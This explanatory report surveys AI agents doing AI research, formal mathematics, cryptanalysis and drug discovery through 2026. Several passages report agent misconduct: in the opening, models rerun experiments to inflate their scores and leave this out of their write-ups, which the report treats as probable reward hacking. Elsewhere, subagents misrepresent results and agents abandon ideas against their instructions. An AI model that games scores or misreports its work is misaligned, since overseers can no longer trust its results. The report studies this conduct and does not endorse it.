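Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. The transcripts show that both models had recognised that rerunning would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but leave open how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or that others had already thought of them. A person would therefore have to check everything before using any of it.

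### Reproducing research that already exists

Companies released newer models while Epoch AI was finishing its study. These models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but they still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch AI gave it the full text of the paper. Finding the right idea seems to be only part of the difficulty.

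Agents have practically solved CORE-Bench, a well-known test of replication. The test gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper, and the agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems had a success rate of about 20% in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether those scores were real. They found 20 tasks in the hardest version that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file the original researchers had left in the folder. Another 15 tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key. After they corrected these problems and added new tasks, the best agent still solved all 39, and several others missed only one. Agents did equally well on 19 tasks from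 fields that were mostly new to the test, including physics and engineering. Scores depended heavily on the scaffold, with GPT-5.4 solving 95% of the tasks in one and 51% in another.

The agents were worse at telling when they had succeeded. Across repeated runs of five of them, 93% of the answers were right, but the agents' average stated confidence was only 32%. None did better than random guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This matters little when a test has an answer key, but in a research project the agent has to decide for itself which results to build on.

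Replication is much harder without the original code. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, requires an agent to rebuild a paper's experiments from its text. The best agent at the time scored 21%, compared with 41% for people with machine-learning PhDs on a subset of the papers. Those scores are long out of date, but the SDPO result suggests the same difficulty in 2026. A paper leaves out many small decisions about settings and data that the original code contains, and a method can fail because of any one of them.

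### Six days on an unpublished question

In July 2026, a team led by researchers at Princeton tested agents without giving them a number to improve, as InnovationEval had. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The papers' authors had spent months on the same questions and could judge the results in detail.

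One question was whether people can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the change in data is harmless.

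Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had a $3,000 budget for running the model, plus separate computing power for experiments. The researchers then graded the two papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personality got a 2 (reject), and the paper on tables got a 1 (strong reject).

NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of human submissions, so the reasons for the rejection are more informative than the rejection itself. Both reviewers found no new contribution, poorly justified data and writing that was very hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the paper on tables, said it was "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal inside the model could work after testing a few without success.

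The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the authors found them interesting and similar to what they had tried early on themselves. The agents did worse when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration and three approaches, but settled on the first after five hours because it showed some positive results. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests. It had more than a hundred hours left, and used them to write an increasingly thorough paper about why the alarm was impossible.

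Feedback did not fix this. Each agent could request reviews from another instance of the model, which was given only the finished paper, and also used outside AI reviewing tools. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. They also put too much weight on the most lenient outside tool. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

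The agents handled the engineering much better than expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for a bug in the scaffold, the extension and a request to make the papers more readable. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents also reported their results honestly, dropping attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught each case. In InnovationEval, by contrast, agents reported inflated scores. Perhaps an agent that has to satisfy a critical reviewer gains less from searching for one good score. The two studies also used different models, which could explain the difference.

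Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, and that reviewers who know a paper comes from AI and have their own answer to its question may judge it harshly. They also acknowledge that several of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The requirement to submit a paper may have pushed the agents towards negative results, because they could not just report that they had failed. But the case against the agents rests on their logs as well as the grades. The logs, which anyone can read, show the agents giving up on ideas after weak tests and ignoring instructions about exploration.

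A better model or scaffold might also have done better, so the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But like the first, it ran tests that were too small and it contributed nothing new. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If that limit also applied in InnovationEval, Fable 5's result there may understate what Anthropic's best models can do.

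### Research taste on a fixed problem

Agents look far more capable in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test from October 2026 that measures research taste separately from programming. It splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Human experts who take the test act as the Researcher and work with the same Coder, so those who program slowly are at no disadvantage.

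Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models cannot learn them in training. A task they designed but did not use gives a good idea of the rest. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, to train a small model that predicts text in all nine as well as possible. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and the two languages count equally. The Researcher therefore has to find out, among other things, how many times it can repeat the same Zulu pages before repetition stops helping.

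Each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The main measure is the compute multiplier,

M = (hours the expert needs) / (hours the model needs)

for both to reach the same score. That score is the final result of whichever did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, M is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them from leading laboratories, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably better than the experts, though how much better is uncertain. The average cost of an attempt was $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

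The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore been mainly in reaching a good result with fewer experiments, and less in outperforming people by a wider margin.

The winning solutions contained little that was original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by novelty, and none included a component that was missing from the literature. Most of the good ones combined several known methods. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed a known method substantially. The lack of originality may therefore not be a weakness specific to AI, though it is often taken as one. Forty hours on one GPU may not be enough for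 anyone to develop something new, or the tasks may not need it.

The models had one clear weakness, the same one that rerunning exploits, which was in telling real improvements from chance variation in the score. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. The best human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

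Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the score on four of the tasks. The Researcher was told that its submission would be graded but not how, so it had to build its own measure of progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts could see the score, so the lower figures also understate how the models would compare with people working without it. Still, a drop of about half is what one would expect if much of an agent's efficiency comes from quick, reliable feedback.

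### Choosing the next step

TasteVal gives the model a set problem and lets it plan from the start. Company researchers more often have to decide what to do next in the middle of a confusing investigation. Anthropic tested this kind of decision using records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 on problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

Anthropic tested models on 129 cases in which a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

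The test included only moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also looked at 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the model won only about 20% of those.

The two figures together suggest how far the model is from replacing the person. Suppose that a share q of all decisions are like the weak ones and the rest like the strong ones. The model would then win a fraction

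0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the comparisons. This is more than half only if q is above about 0.68, meaning that researchers would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. Real decisions also include many that are neither clearly weak nor clearly strong, and a Claude model may favour suggestions that resemble its own, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

The result is more encouraging for people who work with an agent. A researcher who gets a second suggestion at every step can ignore it when their own plan is good and use it when they are about to waste a day. But to benefit, the researcher has to tell these situations apart, and a researcher on a detour has already failed to notice that their plan is bad.

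Models are less capable of choosing a whole project. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with experienced researchers' judgments of which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with those judgments 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. The researchers' score is quite low because experts disagree so much about which ideas are worth pursuing.

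In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026 rather than asking for opinions. The agents chose similar broad directions to the researchers but matched their concrete approaches much less well. The comparison is an imperfect test, since a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

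### Why the same model does well on one test and badly on another

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both of the rejected NeurIPS papers. On TasteVal it had a multiplier of 0.84, meaning it used compute almost as efficiently as the best experts. A version that also wrote its own code did about as well (0.80). A lack of general ability therefore cannot explain the rejections, and differences between the tasks must account for much of the gap in performance.

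On TasteVal, an agent that has chosen a poor approach finds out quickly, because its score stops rising and most results take less than ten minutes to grade. In the case studies, the agents received pages of criticism instead. To use it, they would have had to recognise that one objection invalidated the paper and the other ten did not matter. They could run nearly any experiment, but were bad at recognising when an experiment was too small to settle the question or when to discard several days of work.

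InnovationEval suggests that a score does not help agents much once known methods have been used up. TasteVal compares each solution with a deliberately naive starting point, so combining published techniques can bring large gains. Epoch AI started its agents from a strong method, which left few easy improvements. Prime Intellect's speedrun agents also got stuck when staff required every idea to be new. Agents seem to do best where feedback is fast and known methods can still bring large gains.

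How much this limits them depends on how much of AI research can be done with existing ideas. Anthropic argues that most of it can, because fundamental ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between, people make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. The NanoGPT speedrun supports this view, since most of its progress came from existing ideas. But Muon, one of its few inventions, proved useful well beyond the contest, and an agent that only recombines known methods depends on others for new ones like it.

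Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know what share of the work at leading companies consists of open-ended questions like theirs. Even if the share is small, people may have to do that work before agents have anything useful to optimise. The models in these studies are already behind the newest ones, and nobody has yet published a comparable six-day test of Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on TasteVal.

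## Which scientific results have agents produced, and why in those fields first?

Agents have produced their most impressive scientific results in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. They have also had some success in cryptography, where an attack on a code is easy to check if someone can run it. In biology and medicine, agents have mostly proposed ideas, and people have tested a few of them in the laboratory.

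### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force such as gravity. The open question was whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

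In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that a blow-up, in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite, can happen. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and spins ever faster. The hard part is keeping the force smooth as the speed becomes infinite. It stays smooth because enormous terms in the equation cancel exactly. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences.

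According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on 1 September, when staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to find a blow-up.

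About 100 agents first solved the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in around 50 hours. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other problems and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into a form a computer could check. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

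The agents wrote the proof, but its strategy draws heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had built blow-ups by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. Their constructions needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize problem does not allow, so the main remaining step was to remove the need for such a force.

Credit for that step is disputed. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced blow-ups for several related equations, including the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and rumours about them had prompted OpenAI's attempt. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts he had put into Codex. He was also suspicious of the method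 because he knew of almost nobody else looking for a blow-up with a smooth force.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was published, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair were first on the Euler problem with an outside force. At first the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

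OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because it gave its agents every official version of the problem, and two of those allow a smooth force. But outsiders cannot settle the matter without inspecting the training data, which they cannot do. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the consequence for other scientists, who have to decide whether to trust a company's tools with unpublished work. Either way, the agents built on years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the 88 hours do not measure how long they would take to solve such a problem from scratch.

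In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, also made with a lot of help from AI, of a blow-up with no outside force. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians could trust the result so quickly because Lean, a proof checker, had verified it. Nobody could read 130 billion tokens to check the agents' reasoning.

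Lean is a programming language for mathematics. People or agents write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however they found it. But Lean accepts no gaps, and proofs for human readers skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published results. Translating one into Lean, which mathematicians call formalising it, therefore used to take years.

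A checker also makes it easy to divide up the work. Suppose a theorem T follows from two smaller results, A and B. One agent can prove "if A and B are true, then T is true" while others prove A and B. The agents don't have to read or trust each other's proofs, because Lean's kernel checks each one and rejects any that contain a mistake. The proofs combine into a proof of T as long as all the agents use the same statements of A and B.

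This matters because small risks add up in a long proof. A proof by Anthropic's agents, described below, uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. Suppose that human referees had checked each of them and that each then had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them were right would be

0.999^29,511 ≈ 0.00000000000015

Many of the errors would be easy to repair, but someone would have to find them first.

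Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. If someone defines "smooth" wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People still have to compare the statement with its intended meaning, which Quanta Magazine describes as the crucial part of their checking. The comparison is easy when the theorem fits on one line and harder when the statement depends on many definitions.

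A checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since written a fix. One safeguard is to run important proofs through a second, independently written checker, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

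### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to formalise the theorem, which people expected to take years.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic reports that their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. According to DAPLab (2026), the main idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The tree keeps track of the project's state, so an agent can look up which statements still need a proof and search plain-language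 descriptions for results it can reuse.

People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other mathematics. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular part soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones. Lean could not have done this, because it rejects a faulty proof without showing whether a correct one exists. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component called Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

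The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. It passed two external checkers as well as Lean, and one of them confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. The agents wrote about six billion output tokens. Anthropic has not said what this cost, but a cryptography project described below cost the company about $100,000 for a billion output tokens. At that rate, the Fermat proof would have cost around $600,000, though this is a rough estimate because the two projects used different models.

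Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. He thinks we do learn a great deal about formalisation, and expects the same techniques to expose errors in published work and to check proofs written by AI.

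### The classification of finite simple groups

A formalisation of a much longer proof soon did expose such errors. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians worked out a list of the finite simple groups and proved that it was complete. Their proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

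In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of agents wrote its 43.1 million lines in 24 days. People did more here than in the Fermat project. Engineers and mathematicians gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof and directed their work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

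Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but the team also had to resolve 34 differences from the published work that were more noteworthy. The most substantial was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team had to prove another way, but the classification still held.

This kind of work has sped up quickly. Formalising one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, by hand took 15 people six years, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). A team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in about seven months, ending in August 2026. In early September, one of its members said that a complete formalisation of the classification was still a very long way off, but less than two months later Axiom announced one.

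### The attack on HAWK

Cryptographers have no equivalent of Lean's kernel for most of their questions, but they can often test an attack by running it. HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to resist even quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher developed a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

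HAWK starts with a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and disguises it. An attacker has to recognise the original grid. van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could find the secret key much faster. If the ordinary attack takes 2ᵏ steps, the faster one takes about the square root of that,

√(2ᵏ) = 2^(k/2)

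so the number of bits of security falls by half. What they had not shown was whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK.

Several agents read the literature, worked through the mathematics and ran experiments. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that made it attractive. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

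This result was easy to check because Anthropic released the program. It takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes to run on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). If it recovers a secret key, the attack works, so the person running it doesn't need to follow the mathematics.

It is less clear how much the agents contributed. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing, and the article adds that a person reached similar results later that week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, thinks the harder part is finding the right direction. The attack defeated a design that experts had examined for two years, but the cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that it contains no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more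 thorough use of known tools. Agents worked similarly in the speedruns and on TasteVal.

Claude Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, weakened from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. At first Claude kept responding that there was nothing to find, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something worth publishing. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but nobody can ever run it, because it requires the attacker to obtain encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice.

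The model found the AES attack in about a week, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the same as for HAWK. Two researchers who were not cryptographers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the attack was correct. Experts would probably have been faster, but even they could not have settled the question by running a program for an afternoon. Green concludes that "Verifiability is now the bottleneck", because models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones.

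### Ideas tested at the bench

Google's Co-Scientist produces biological hypotheses. According to Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the user states a research goal, and some agents propose explanations or treatments based on the literature. Other agents criticise these proposals, compare them in a tournament and improve the better ones. A model judges the tournament, so a high rank does not show that a hypothesis is true, and biologists usually have to do an experiment to check it.

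In one test, the researchers asked Co-Scientist which approved drugs might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five to test in the laboratory. Three stopped leukaemia cells from growing. The test was fairly easy because there was already evidence for some of the candidates. One of the three, binimetinib, had already been in a clinical trial in leukaemia patients, with limited success.

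The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this cancer, even in the laboratory. Experts again chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth in one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while cells without the cancer needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect, so there may be a dose that harms only the cancer. But in two of the other three types, halving growth took about five and ten times the concentration needed in cells without the cancer, so a dose high enough to stop those cancers would probably do more harm to other cells.

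A second project had a human comparison. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that he picked two candidates himself and that Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of his worked in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. This looks like a clear win, but only five drugs were in the comparison. If two of the five work and the picks are random, the chance that both are among Co-Scientist's three is

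3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3

so the result is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert.

In the most widely told case, Co-Scientist proposed an answer that researchers had already found by experiment but not yet published. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of bacterial DNA, some of which carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species. They found that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into new hosts. Co-Scientist returned five explanations within two days and ranked this one first. Google DeepMind says the idea would have saved the team years if they had had it at the start. That may be true, but Penadés could recognise the right answer immediately because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that had not done them would still have needed to test the five explanations.

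Robin, a system from FutureHouse, also helps interpret the experiments. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* describes how it combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. The researchers applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested looking for drugs that help retinal cells clear away waste. Experts chose the most feasible suggestions, and people did the laboratory work. Robin analysed the results and proposed further experiments. Its best-known candidate is ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for glaucoma.

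The drug had the expected effect in cells, including cells taken directly from human retinas (Ghareeb 2026, *Robin*). The team estimated that Robin cut the time needed to prepare for an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI*. Robin cannot yet write laboratory instructions precise enough to follow, and its data-analysis agent needs careful prompts from experts. Nature Asia notes that Robin's drug candidates still need preclinical and clinical testing. No patient has yet benefited from any of these suggestions, and many drugs that work in cells fail in people.

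### Rentosertib

Rentosertib shows how long the remaining tests can take. It is Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company used specialised AI models, not agents like those above, to choose a protein to target and design a molecule that blocks it. Insilico says it took about 18 months, ending in early 2021, to get from starting the search to choosing the molecule. This stage usually takes several years.

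Safety studies and early clinical trials took up most of the next five and a half years. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. The result was encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show that the drug works. On 9 September 2026, the first patient received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually require. In its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

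Testing would then have taken about nine years in all, six times as long as the search for the molecule. Even if AI had found the molecule instantly, patients would have waited only about a year and a half less. AI can help design a trial or find suitable patients, but doctors still have to wait to see whether their lungs get worse.

### Why cheap checking matters

A simple calculation shows why results came first in fields with cheap checks. If an idea takes g hours of work to produce and v hours to check, and a fraction p of ideas turn out to be right, then each confirmed result takes on average

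(g + v) / p

hours. Agents have mainly reduced g. In mathematics v is small once a proof is in Lean, so a fall in g reduces the total almost in proportion. If g falls from 300 hours to 2, as the team behind Robin estimated, but each test takes 2,000 hours of laboratory work, the total falls from 2,300 hours to 2,002, or by 13%.

Raising p helps in every field, but it matters most where each failure is expensive. If twice as many of the drugs that enter clinical trials worked, each successful drug would cost about half as much. But choosing better ideas takes research taste, and agents are less reliable at that. Nobody has yet tested enough drug candidates from agents to know whether they fail less often than candidates from people.

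Mathematics came first partly because its results are easy to check, but also because it needs no equipment, it suits reinforcement learning, much of its literature is available as text, and companies choose famous problems partly for the publicity. The comparison between HAWK and AES is clearer evidence that easy checking matters, because the field, the model and the cost of the search were the same and only the check differed.

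When answers are easy to check, thousands of agents can fail without taking up anyone's time, but that does not make a hard problem easy. OpenAI tried its agents on every open Millennium problem that September and announced a solution to only one, although an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of those problems, followed in November.

Companies including Google DeepMind are investing in automated laboratories to make experiments cheaper too. These laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are at an early stage. They can run many experiments at once, but cells still take time to grow and reactions to finish.

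## Is science as a whole moving faster?

The proofs and the broken signature scheme show what agents can do at their best, but they don't show how fast science is moving. Companies publicise their successes, while a field produces thousands of results a year that nobody outside it hears about. An agent may also solve a problem that a person would have solved a few months later, or draw researchers away from other work, so a publicised result could have a large effect on its field or almost none.

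A better test is whether discoveries now arrive at a higher rate. If a field made n₁ discoveries in an earlier period of length t₁ and n₂ in a later period of length t₂, its acceleration is

A = (n₂ / t₂) / (n₁ / t₁)

An acceleration appears as a steeper slope on a chart of the running total. This test works even when researchers don't mention using AI, but it doesn't show what caused the acceleration.

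### Public records of discoveries

For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR applied this test to all the public records it could find. It looked for a change of slope around January 2026 and found a sharp one only in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | In 2026, up to | A | Share credited to AI |
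|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 | 46% |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 | 1% |

By early August, the US national database, which covers all kinds of software, had recorded as many vulnerabilities as in all of 2025, a rate about 1.7 times as high. The credits for finding vulnerabilities are a poor guide to how much of this comes from AI. Microsoft credits AI for only 1% of its vulnerabilities but has told customers to expect more security fixes because AI is helping defenders find problems. The credits for cURL may instead overstate AI's role, since 14 of the 15 name only a finder's employer, a company that works on AI security.

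Many of the newly found vulnerabilities are minor. In the sources that grade severity, the serious categories have generally grown less than the rest. cURL is an exception, with 14 vulnerabilities above the lowest grade in less than half of 2026, compared with 2 in all of 2025. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed rose by 45%. The additional vulnerabilities may matter less, but attacks can come months or years after disclosure, and finding a flaw is still useful if someone fixes it before anyone attacks it.

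The evidence for mathematics was weaker. METR checked how quickly mathematicians have been solving problems on several existing lists of open problems. One was Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Mathematicians solved 13 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, they solved two more and half of another. AI was involved in one of the two full solutions and in the half solution.

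That looks faster, but it could easily be luck. At the old rate, seven months would bring an average of λ ≈ 1.1 solutions. If solutions arrive at random and the half counts as a whole, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.10

Any change in pace would be clearer in a longer list of problems, such as the hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The number solved each year seems to have jumped in 2026, with many solutions credited to AI. But METR had to guess the solution dates from papers cited on a website, and the same data show a jump in 2024 that METR cannot explain.

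METR's data end just before the most famous results. In the 26 years to August 2026, mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI-assisted proofs then settled two more within three months, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. At the old rate, the chance of two in three months would be about 1 in 20,000, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. However, companies assigned thousands of agents to these problems because they are famous, so the pace of progress on them is probably a poor guide to the pace of ordinary mathematics.

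The third area was optimisation, in which people try to make a program faster or better by some fixed measure. METR looked at seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in any of them. This is surprising, because agents do best at problems where solutions can be scored easily and reliably.

Some of the seven could hardly have shown an effect yet. The company Gurobi reports the speed of its optimisation software once a year, and its latest figure is from 2025. The rules of a prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text forbid GPUs, and nobody has set a new record since October 2023. The theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices has barely moved since 1990.

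Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve, is a better test. Every new version plays 20,000 games against the same old version on the same machine. Since 2013, the program has gained around 50 points a year on Elo, the rating scale chess players use, and that rate has not changed. A language model is credited in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR counted five contributions by AI, which account for a fairly small share of the progress.

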